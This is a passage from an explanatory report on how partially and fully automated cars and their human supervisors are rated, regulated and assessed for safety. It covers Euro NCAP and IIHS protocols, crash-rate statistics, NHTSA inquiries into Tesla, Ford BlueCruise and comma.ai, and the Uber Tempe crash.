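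This is the closest any of the ratings comes to treating the car and the driver as a joint system, but the engagement score is a sum of design features. Driver monitoring provides only 25 of the 100 points, as many as the system's name, advertising and instructions together. A name with a form of the word "assist" earns 10 points, and one containing "auto" or "pilot" earns none. In principle, a car with no driver monitoring could score 75, but it would get no driver monitoring points in the star rating. A car that offers assisted driving gets those points only if it earns at least half the marks in this protocol for monitoring and at least half for how it shares the steering.

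Testers assess shared steering by turning the wheel through a small swerve, as if to avoid a pothole, and measuring how hard the automation resists. Cars score best if they let the driver steer and keep assisting. The NTSB cites evidence that shared steering keeps drivers more engaged, which fits the simulator results of George and colleagues. The protocol also gives a bonus to cars that lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the journey after three distractions in half an hour.

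The grading is more lenient than the star rating on the timing of alerts. A car that normally warns after 3 seconds may wait up to 4.5 with the automation on, as long as it returns to the normal limit in at least one demanding situation, such as complex traffic. On an empty motorway like the one in San Antonio, a car could wait the full 4.5 seconds, only half a second less than Ford's limit. Drivers tend to look away on easy roads, though a carmaker could argue that an alert there is more likely to annoy them.

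Some of the driving tests are directly relevant to the BlueCruise crashes. Since 2024, Euro NCAP has tested how adaptive cruise control responds to stationary vehicles, and it now tests at up to 130 km/h, slightly faster than the San Antonio car was going. But the two tests with a stationary car are worth only 6 of the 100 driving points, so a car could fail both and still get a good grade.

In the 2025 gradings, the Kia EV3, Porsche Macan, Renault 5 and Toyota bZ4X scored highly, while the Tesla Model S and Volvo EX30 scored lower, according to GB News' *The new rules aim to assess how vehicles deal with real-life scenarios*.

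### The American ratings

Consumer Reports began rating Level 2 systems in 2023, and IIHS began in 2024. IIHS tests how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a driver holding a phone-sized block, and whether it mistakes a weight hung on the steering wheel for the driver's hands. It also tests how alerts escalate and whether the driver can use the automation with safety features such as emergency braking switched off. Consumer Reports gives credit for keeping the driver engaged too, but it also rates the system's capability and ease of use.

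In its first results, in March 2024, IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. It rated BlueCruise poor, although Consumer Reports had ranked it first the year before. The NTSB takes the two organisations' disagreement about some of the same vehicles as a sign that the industry has no agreed view of what a safe Level 2 system is. The NTSB also says that both rated BlueCruise well against its competitors, which can be true of IIHS only in a relative sense.

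The two ratings can disagree without either being wrong, because a system can be pleasant to use and good at watching the driver's eyes and still let the driver turn off the emergency brakes. Neither organisation evaluates how adaptive cruise control performs, so neither could have warned buyers about the 65 mph cut-off in BlueCruise's cruise control. The ratings also don't estimate crash rates, so a better grade doesn't establish that a car's owners crash less.

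A rating also relies on the tested car behaving like others of its model, and behaving the same way from one day to the next. Around 2020, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, and a colleague took three Tesla Model 3s through four scenarios, with ten runs each, to see whether the cars alerted the driver consistently. The alerts varied considerably, both between cars and between runs of the same car.

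At the time, Tesla inferred attention mainly from force on the steering wheel, a weak signal. Before the fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds of that time, according to the NTSB. Tesla has since added a camera that watches the driver and changed the software many times, so these test results don't describe its current cars.

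Her method of repeating the same run is still useful, although even ten alerts in ten runs would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the car alerts the driver at least 74 percent of the time. Euro NCAP instead spreads its spot checks over different gaze points, which covers more behaviours but is poor at revealing warnings that work on some runs and fail on others.

### UN Regulation 171 and the Tesla vote

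In Europe a carmaker needs approval before it can sell a car, and UN Regulation 171 sets the conditions for Level 2 systems. The car must check the driver's hands and eyes, warn in escalating steps if they disengage, and slow to a stop if they don't respond. When the driver looks away, the car must warn them within about 5 seconds, similar to Ford's limit in BlueCruise cars.

Separate EU legislation has required basic distraction warnings in new models since July 2024 and in all new vehicles from July 2026, according to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*.

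Regulation 171 also requires the carmaker to keep monitoring its cars after approval and report safety-critical events to the authority. Of the approval rules and ratings discussed here, it is the only one that routinely collects evidence on ordinary owners. These reports could show how often the car and driver together have safety-critical events, if carmakers also reported the distance driven and used the same definition of an event.

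The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under the regulation in April 2026. It then sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, as Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. Researchers therefore can't check what evidence RDW had about how attentively people supervise the system.

Nearly a dozen other countries followed with national approvals, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*. Approval across the whole EU needs a vote of the member states in a technical committee, which has discussed the system at two meetings without voting, according to The News International's *EU delays key talks to approving Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). The October agenda set aside 25 minutes for it, as Loupia (2026) noted in *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée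 de son FSD dans l'Union européenne*. The next meeting moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed the last date in Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for road safety, still described a vote on that day as only possible in its *Q&A* (2026).

The result is hard to predict. Italy's endorsement in November brought the number of supporting countries to 12 of 27, three short of what Tesla needs (Prior 2026, *Foreign Policy Journal*). The countries in favour must also contain 65 percent of the EU's population, so the large ones are important. Germany's transport minister backs quick approval (Stan 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*).

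Tesla has already made concessions. It renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving after regulators objected to the old name. In November, RDW approved lowering the margin by which the car may exceed the speed limit from 50 percent to 10 percent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make safety changes before EU-wide approval (Jakobi, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

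A lower speed gives an inattentive driver more time, and a more modest name may help too. In an IIHS survey cited by the NTSB, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent across three makes. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more things other than driving. The survey can't separate the effect of a system's name from the effects of the system itself or of who chooses to buy it.

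### The United States and China

American carmakers certify their own cars and need no approval before selling them. When the NTSB published its BlueCruise report in March 2026, the United States had no performance standard for driver monitoring, and the Department of Transportation's policy on automated vehicles covered only Levels 3 to 5.

The NTSB had asked NHTSA in 2020 to develop such a standard with SAE International and then make it compulsory. In 2025, NHTSA told investigators that SAE had shown little interest, but that the agency had enough expertise to write the standard on its own. NHTSA presented early research results that November.

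In April 2026 letters, the NTSB (2026) replaced the earlier requests with more specific ones. It asked NHTSA to require all new Level 2 cars to have the monitoring improvements that the NTSB had recommended to Ford. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 design, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can handle. The NTSB requested replies within 90 days, by mid-July, but it has no power to make either body act.

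China may end up with stricter rules than the United States. In September 2025 its industry ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, planned to take effect in 2027. The draft requires cars to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, and to warn them. Like the European rules, it specifies what the car must do, so a car could comply even if its owners were often inattentive.

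### How much inattention remains

Real drivers behave differently from a test driver who looks at the screen on cue. In a 2025 field study by Mueller and colleagues that the NTSB cites, people using a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel got an initial hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. A laboratory test would show the system working properly because it warns the driver each time, but it wouldn't record that drivers kept taking their hands off the wheel.

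Suppose a monitoring system recognises 80 percent of long looks away from the road, which is Euro NCAP's indicative figure. If one car's drivers take 5 such looks per 100 miles, the system misses 1. If another car steers so smoothly that its drivers take 50, the same system misses 10. It catches the other 40, but each of those has already lasted at least 3 seconds when the warning comes. Both cars would get the same score for driver monitoring, although the second car's drivers spend far more time looking away from the road.

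To compare the two cars, testers would need to record ordinary owners over several months, with the automation on and off, and count the long looks away from the road that still occur despite the alerts. This would be slow and expensive, and the carmaker might update the software before the results arrived. Euro NCAP hopes to introduce more limited on-road tests of driver monitoring in about three years, possibly with technicians wearing eye-tracking glasses, according to What Car?'s *2026 car safety update*. Those tests would measure false warnings in real traffic, but they wouldn't show how ordinary owners behave, because the technicians would know they were testing the camera.

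## What do crash records show about the driver and the system together?

Crash records kept by police, insurers and carmakers are evidence of how ordinary owners behave when nobody is testing them. A crash happens when neither the car nor the driver prevents it, so the crash rate with the automation on measures the joint failure rate directly, without first estimating the driver's miss probability $m$. The rate includes crashes involving owners who were drunk or had grown complacent over months, and crashes that drivers caused by intervening when they shouldn't have.

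The crash rate is still hard to interpret. Serious crashes are rare, and American carmakers don't have to report how many miles their customers drive with the automation on. Judging effectiveness also requires knowing how the same drivers would have done without the automation, but the usual comparison is with other people driving older cars on harder roads.

### How many miles are enough?

The best-known estimate comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. The reasoning is the same as in the controllability test, with miles in place of drivers. To rule out a death rate of $p$ or more per mile with 95 percent confidence, a company needs $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln (1-p)$ miles without a death.

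The American traffic death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Putting $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ into the formula gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the lower bound, because a car about as safe as a human driver would probably kill someone along the way. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a company would need to observe 96 deaths to estimate the car's death rate to within 20 percent. At the human death rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

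Injuries are easier to count than deaths. Drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a system matches that rate. But a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because a car could avoid most low-speed collisions in town and still hit stopped cars at 75 mph.

RAND's figures are for driverless cars tested by their makers. Supervised systems accumulate miles much faster because customers drive the cars. The earlier estimate for the Teslas in the MIT study was 4,300 miles a year per car with the automation on. At that rate, a million owners would reach 8.8 billion miles in about two years. Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles this way. For the most widely used systems, finding a fair comparison is a bigger problem than collecting miles. Collecting enough miles is still a problem for small fleets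 and new software versions.

#### Starting from what engineers already know

RAND's calculation leaves out anything an assessor learned about the car before it went on the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. The assessor starts with confidence $\theta$ that the car already meets an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, set a hundred times safer than human drivers, and assumes almost nothing else about its failure rate.

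Many probability distributions fit that belief. Zhao and colleagues use the one least favourable to the car, which puts all the remaining probability just above $p$, where a bad car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. For a car with no deaths so far, their result simplifies to

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

where $c$ is the confidence the assessor wants to reach. With $c$ at 95 percent and the same target as RAND's, an assessor who starts out 90 percent confident needs 69 million miles, and one who starts out 10 percent confident needs 476 million. A starting confidence of about 49 percent gives RAND's 275 million. At 95 percent the formula gives zero, because the assessor already believed the claim.

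The saving depends on how well $\theta$ is justified. For a driverless car, the justification might be verified back-up systems. For a supervised car, $\theta$ has to include confidence in the driver, and an assessor has little basis for being 90 percent sure how owners will behave after six months.

A single death also raises the mileage the method requires for the same target, from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles at a starting confidence of 90 percent. The least favourable assumption is now that a car meeting the goal would be almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that the car does not meet it. The size of the increase depends on how close to perfect the assessor thinks a car could be, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in $10^{15}$ miles.

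Software updates cause a similar problem. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. If a carmaker sends out new software every few months, each version could be out of date before it has driven far enough.

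### Are the miles comparable?

Tesla publishes the best-known crash rates for a supervised system. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, one per 993,000 miles for Teslas driven without it, and one per 702,000 miles for the United States as a whole. Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, which sensibly includes crashes where the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment.

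On these figures, Teslas on Autopilot go nine times as far between crashes as the average American car. But Teslas driven by hand also go 1.4 times as far as the average, and Autopilot can't explain that. Teslas are newer than most cars and have automatic emergency braking, and their owners probably differ from the average driver in age and income.

Comparing Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas driven manually removes most of the differences between cars, but not the differences between the roads they are driven on. The table shows an invented example in which the automation has no effect on safety. Drivers have 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 on other roads, whether the automation is on or off.

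| | Share of miles on motorways | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Automation on | 90% | 0.65 |
| Automation off | 30% | 1.55 |

The automation appears to prevent 58 percent of crashes. If it actually made crashes 25 percent more frequent on both kinds of road, it would still appear to prevent 48 percent.

Teslas on Autopilot went 6.4 times as far between crashes as Teslas driven without it, and differences in road type probably can't explain the whole gap. Even if every Autopilot mile were on a motorway and only 30 percent of the others were, other roads would have to be nearly nine times as dangerous as motorways to account for it. Drivers' choices add to the gap, since they may switch Autopilot off in heavy rain or roadworks, and those more dangerous miles then count as miles without it. Some of the gap could also be a real safety benefit.

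Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, tried to correct earlier Tesla figures, which showed a smaller gap, for road type and driver age. Most of the apparent advantage over hand-driven Teslas disappeared. He had to take the adjustments from other data, because Tesla doesn't publish its drivers' ages or a breakdown detailed enough to check the adjustments. The correction therefore shows that Tesla's figures are compatible with little or no benefit, but it doesn't show that there is none.

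Tesla began publishing separate figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in late 2025, claiming about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. The system also drives on city streets, so road type should affect the comparison less. But drivers still choose when to use it, and the comparison again mixes the effect of the software with those of the car and its owner.

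### Cars with the feature against cars without it

Researchers can avoid the question of when drivers switch partial automation on by counting all of a car's crashes, whether or not the system was on. They compare cars that have partial automation with the same or similar models that have only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking and lane departure warning.

A 2024 IIHS study by Cicchino covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. According to the NTSB's BlueCruise report, IIHS found that cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates after controlling for other factors, including headlight quality. IIHS concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience feature.

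The headlights matter because carmakers tend to sell optional equipment in bundles. If the version of a car with lane centring also has better headlights, a simple comparison will count crashes prevented by the headlights as crashes prevented by the automation.

The Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, makes similar comparisons with insurance claims, which include many minor crashes that never reach the police. Its results are similar. Claims fall when cars have automatic braking, but the institute has found little sign of a further fall when the cars also have lane centring.

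A study of this design could easily miss a real effect. Suppose drivers use the automation for 10 percent of their miles, and those easy miles contain 5 percent of their crashes. If the automation halved the crashes there, the car's total would fall by only 2.5 percent. Researchers would need about 25,000 crashes in each group to detect that reliably. The study could also miss an increase of that size, so the finding of no benefit doesn't rule out modest harm.

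The cars in the study are also old, and none had the later hands-free systems, which drivers may use for more of their miles and watch less closely. The NTSB takes the study as a reason to keep assessing such systems. That seems right, since a buyer in 2026 can learn little from the study about a current car.

### What the crash-reporting order misses

Some of these problems would be easier to solve if regulators knew about every crash that happened with the automation on. Since 2021, an order from NHTSA has required carmakers to report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash

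- killed someone or sent someone to hospital,
- involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, or
- set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow.

The 30-second window is generous, so the database includes crashes that the automation had nothing to do with. It also misses many crashes, because a carmaker can only report those it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators called.

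Both cars could send data to Ford, but the data didn't include whether an airbag had deployed. In Philadelphia, the car made an automatic emergency call, but the call contained nothing about BlueCruise. Of the 35 crashes Ford reported up to December 2025, the database lists the cars' own transmissions as a source for only two, and one of those involved a developmental system under test.

Tesla's cars report their own crashes, which greatly raises the company's count. By December 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85 percent of the total. The next two carmakers had filed 99 and 60, and nine had filed fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars may well crash more often with the automation on, or their owners may use it more. But more than half of new cars from nine other large manufacturers had lane centring by model year 2023, so the NTSB concludes that the database probably misses many crashes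 involving other makes. A carmaker's rank by number of reports mostly reflects how well it can detect its own cars' crashes.

Even complete crash counts would not give a crash rate without the number of miles driven with the automation on. In 2017, after the first fatal crash it investigated involving partial automation, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make carmakers report those miles. In its 2026 report, the NTSB closed the request, classifying NHTSA's response as "unacceptable action", and criticised the agency for dropping a plan to consider new data-recording rules. The NTSB now wants new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of a crash automatically and to record whether the automation was on and what alerts the driver received. In the European Union, new cars already have to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

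Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* proposes a simpler fix, which is to require any carmaker that can receive data from its cars to find and report their crashes. Carmakers would no longer benefit from not looking for crashes, though the rule might also encourage them to collect less data.

Even when crash reports arrive, outsiders can't always use them. Popa describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stopped in live traffic lanes. In the public records, Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same difficulty with other deaths. Without those reasons, researchers can't tell whether the software stopped the car, the driver did, or something broke, so they can't assign the crash to the automation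 failures $\lambda$ or to the harmful interventions $w$.

### The Autopilot inquiry

When NHTSA investigates a possible safety defect, it can demand information that the public records leave out. It does not need a crash rate to establish that a design leaves drivers unable or unlikely to do their part, even if the car works as its maker intended.

NHTSA's largest inquiry of this kind concerned Tesla's Autopilot. The agency opened it in 2021 after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles, and closed it in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It excluded about half of them, for example because there was too little data or another vehicle had caused the crash. The other 467 fell into three groups.

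| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid | 211 |
| The driver switched off the steering by accident and the car left the road | 111 |
| The car left the road in low grip, such as on a wet surface | 145 |

In the first group, which includes the BlueCruise crashes, the automation made an error that the driver didn't correct. The second group is mode confusion, in which the driver believed the car was still steering. Separate tests of Autopilot's steering and the driver's eyesight would have found nothing wrong in those 111 cases.

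NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak for a system they could use so freely. The crash records show how the failures happen and that many were avoidable. But they include neither mileage nor the times drivers caught the same errors, so they can't show how often an average owner would crash.

Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023, with a software update that added more prominent alerts and more checks on attention. When NHTSA closed the main inquiry, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. *Tesla autopilot nhtsa investigation recall software fix* lists the agency's reasons: cars with the new software had crashed, NHTSA had concerns from its own tests, and some of the changes required owners to opt in or let them switch back.

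Optional alerts are least likely to reach the drivers who need them, because owners who choose extra reminders to watch the road were probably already watching it.

NHTSA also found that Autopilot could discourage drivers from correcting the steering, because doing so switched off lane centring. Euro NCAP rewards the opposite approach, in which the driver and the system share the steering. Adding more alerts doesn't remove that disincentive.

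Crash counts would be slow to show whether the recall worked. If the new alerts prevented a fifth of the crashes, NHTSA would need about 350 crashes before the change and 280 after it, over equal mileage, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Both numbers exceed the 211 frontal crashes in the original inquiry. Studying how drivers respond to the new alerts would give an answer sooner, provided ordinary owners respond the same way as the drivers studied.

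### Tesla's supervised self-driving in 2026

NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In October 2024, it opened an inquiry into four crashes in poor visibility, such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. It found more crashes, and on 18 March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a decision on a recall. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

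Tesla's system relies on cameras alone, and its software is supposed to detect when they can no longer see well and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reviews, the software either didn't detect the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

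This section examines $d$, the share of failures that the car detects early enough to warn the driver. An alert half a second before impact is logged as a warning, but it comes too late for the driver to respond, so the failure is effectively silent. Glare and fog make it hard for both the car and the driver to see.

Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023 to NHTSA. At the time, the reporting order required carmakers to report a death within one day of learning of it, so Tesla either learned of the crash seven months after it happened or reported it late. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents NHTSA had identified.

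The inquiry also shows that good data transmission doesn't guarantee complete reporting. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in how it stored and labelled its data had prevented it from identifying these crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The new stage of the inquiry focuses on whether the system can alert drivers "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026).

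On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The questions cover the marketing as well as the cameras, according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 快科技. NHTSA asked about 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, that might make the system seem more capable than it is. It also asked about a 2024 change that turned the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Either the statements or the alert change could raise the driver's miss probability without changing how the car drives. Tesla had until 12 August to answer.

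A separate inquiry, opened in 2025, covers 58 incidents in which Teslas using the software reportedly broke traffic laws. The incidents led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries, according to the Associated Press. NHTSA also lists 46 special investigations of individual Tesla crashes from the past decade, including the one in Katy.

### An add-on that nobody tested with the car

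On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into comma.ai, whose openpilot software was a source of the takeover data discussed earlier. Owners fit a $999 device to the windscreen and connect it to the car's controls. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the crashes involved stopped vehicles and injured 11 other people. Both BlueCruise cars also hit stopped vehicles.

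In one crash, apparently in Louisiana in February, a 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit a parked police car whose warning lights were flashing, and two passengers in the Toyota's back seat died. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), the Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of comma.ai's software modified by outside developers. The same report notes that comma.ai's website warns about stationary vehicles in the lane and says the software limits how hard it can brake.

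In such a car, Toyota designed the brakes and the cruise control, comma.ai designed the camera that watches the driver, and other developers changed the software that connects them. Each part may work as its designer intended, but nobody had to test the combination with ordinary drivers, and no safety rating covers it.

The inquiry is at its first stage, and 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) cautions that a device being switched on doesn't prove that it was driving. The article puts the number of devices at about 30,000. If each car covers 13,000 miles a year and the device steers for a third of them, the fleet covers about 130 million miles a year with the device steering. At the national rate that RAND used, about 1.4 deaths a year would be expected over that distance. Three deaths over an unknown period therefore can't show whether these cars are more dangerous than average. Evidence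 of a defect has to come from how the crashes happened, as it did with Autopilot.

### A jury divides the fault

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami had to decide how much the driver and the car had each contributed to a fatal crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

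McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla argued that no car of that time could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. The jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

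The 67 and 33 percent figures divide responsibility for the crash, and an engineer can't read them as shares of its cause. The crash might not have happened if McGee had looked up, or if the car had refused to run Autopilot on that road and he had therefore been watching it. The verdict is also one jury's view of one crash, involving software that Tesla has since replaced.

The jury found Tesla partly liable even though McGee was looking for his phone with his foot on the accelerator. In a test of the driver alone, those actions would have put all the blame on him. Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and said it would appeal.

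## Does the problem end when nobody sits in the driver's seat?

A driverless car has no driver to share the fault with its maker, as George McGee did, but it still depends on people. Koopman sorts them into six roles. Operators steer or control the speed, supervisors watch and step in, deciders answer questions that the car sends them, and responders deal with incidents. The other two roles are standing by and maintaining the vehicles. People in any role can work on site or over a data link.

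Supervisors and deciders need very different tests because a supervisor, like a Level 2 driver, has to notice a problem unaided, while a decider waits for a request. A Level 4 service replaces supervisors with deciders, so its cars have to detect when they need help. Most companies first test their cars with a supervisor aboard.

### Tempe: one supervisor and a one-second delay

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel. In its 2019 report, the NTSB found that the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. It discarded the record of her movement whenever the label changed, so it couldn't predict that she would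 walk into the car's path. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings.

The software detected a collision course 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to act in the meantime. The car sounded an alert and began to slow 0.2 seconds before impact.

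The safety driver had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards a phone streaming a television show, and looked up roughly a second before the crash. The NTSB thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly, and it named the driver's distraction as the probable cause.

It also blamed Uber's supervision of its staff. A camera filmed the safety drivers, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with the braking turned on, varying how Herzberg moved, and the car avoided her in 17 of 20 runs.

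The one-second pause is a defensible way to filter out false alarms if somebody is watching the road. Uber kept the pause but removed the second person and neglected to check on the driver. The pause could have passed a review of the software alone, and would not have come up in a review of only the driver's record. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber.

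### Safety drivers at work

Uber's driver was alone with a car that seldom needed her, the situation Koopman and Osyk describe as the valley of degraded supervision. Little research exists on how safety drivers cope with it. In *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers in China, from eight companies, between March and July 2022. The drivers had an average of 6.8 years of professional driving experience, and many had driven taxis or worked for ride-hailing platforms.

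Chu and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had supervised Level 4 cars. In difficulty, these cars pulled over or entered some other safe state instead of handing over control, so the drivers had to judge continuously whether the car could cope and take over before a risk developed. Chu and colleagues report tension between what companies wanted from takeovers and what individual drivers were inclined to do, and that it was often unclear who was responsible when something went wrong. These conditions could raise the miss probability $m$ even among skilled drivers, since someone who expects to justify every takeover may hesitate. But interviews with volunteers can't show how often anyone hesitated, and nine of the 26 had already left the job.

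### Avride: too late to intervene

NHTSA opened an inquiry in May 2026 into Avride, whose test cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) reports 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one with an alleged minor injury. In each crash, Avride's software was driving with an operator in the driver's seat. Videos showed the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped or slow traffic, and hitting objects that partly blocked the lane.

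Avride replied that most of its cars had been travelling at low speed and that other road users had set off many of the events, according to The Autopian's *This autonomous vehicle firm is being investigated for crashes with safety drivers*. In August it nevertheless recalled the software on 223 vehicles. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), states that the software could steer into an adjacent lane with so little warning that the operator had "inadequate time to intervene effectively". (The filing puts the number of incidents behind the inquiry at 21.)

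The operator's attentiveness hardly matters for that fault, which resembles the sudden swerve that Koopman classes as a design defect. Avride restricted the software's lane changes, which makes failures rarer, and added a collision warning for the operator, which should help with any that remain. The recall doesn't explain the crashes with stopped vehicles or with objects in the lane. An operator would normally see those coming, so what the operators were looking at and how long they waited for the car to react probably matter more in those crashes.

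### Tesla's monitors

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. The monitor usually rode in the front passenger seat and could stop the car but not steer it. In May 2026 the company released its accounts of 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a monitor aboard. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarises each crash, and the crashes fall into four groups.

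| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| A road user or a dog ran into the Tesla, or into its path | 9 |
| The software drove the Tesla into something stationary | 5 |
| A remote operator drove the Tesla into something stationary | 2 |
| A tyre burst and the car touched a kerb while pulling over | 1 |

A monitor could have done little about the nine crashes in the first row, since the Tesla was standing still in six of them. The five in the second row involved a metal chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a kerb and a tow truck, at speeds of 1 to 18 mph. The monitor did not prevent any of these, although it is hard to see a rear wheel approaching a kerb from the passenger seat.

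The five misses don't give a miss rate, because the accounts leave out every chain and pole that a monitor did stop for. The investment newsletter Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 19 crashes with monitors and 24 without by the end of September 2026. The cars without monitors had covered nearly 2 million miles, or about one crash per 80,000 miles. To tell how much difference the monitors made, we would also need the mileage of the monitored cars and a way to separate the crashes that other drivers caused.

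Tesla still uses test drivers for its newer Cybercab, although the car has no conventional driver's role in service. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers the model's first two months of service. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, the only two crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver aboard, while the cars operating without a driver were going no faster than about 8 km/h when they crashed. The difference in injuries probably reflects the speed of the tests more than anything the drivers did.

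### How a car gets help

Once the human monitor leaves the car, its main human contact is a remote assistant. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works, and Motional's reply describes the process most clearly. When its car encounters an ambiguous situation, such as odd traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops or slows to a crawl and sends a request with some context and a proposed plan. An agent in Las Vegas sees the exterior camera and sensor feeds, but nothing from inside the cabin. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage. The software then checks the surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if that check finds it safe.

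Waymo's staff get live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors have detected, according to Techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*. The recordings help an assistant who, like Bainbridge's plant supervisors, joins a situation already under way.

The car is supposed to stay safe even if no answer comes. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that an Aurora driverless truck would pull off the motorway. Motional's cars remain stopped, and the company may send someone in person. Whether waiting is harmless depends on where the car stops, since a robotaxi stopped in the middle of a junction blocks it.

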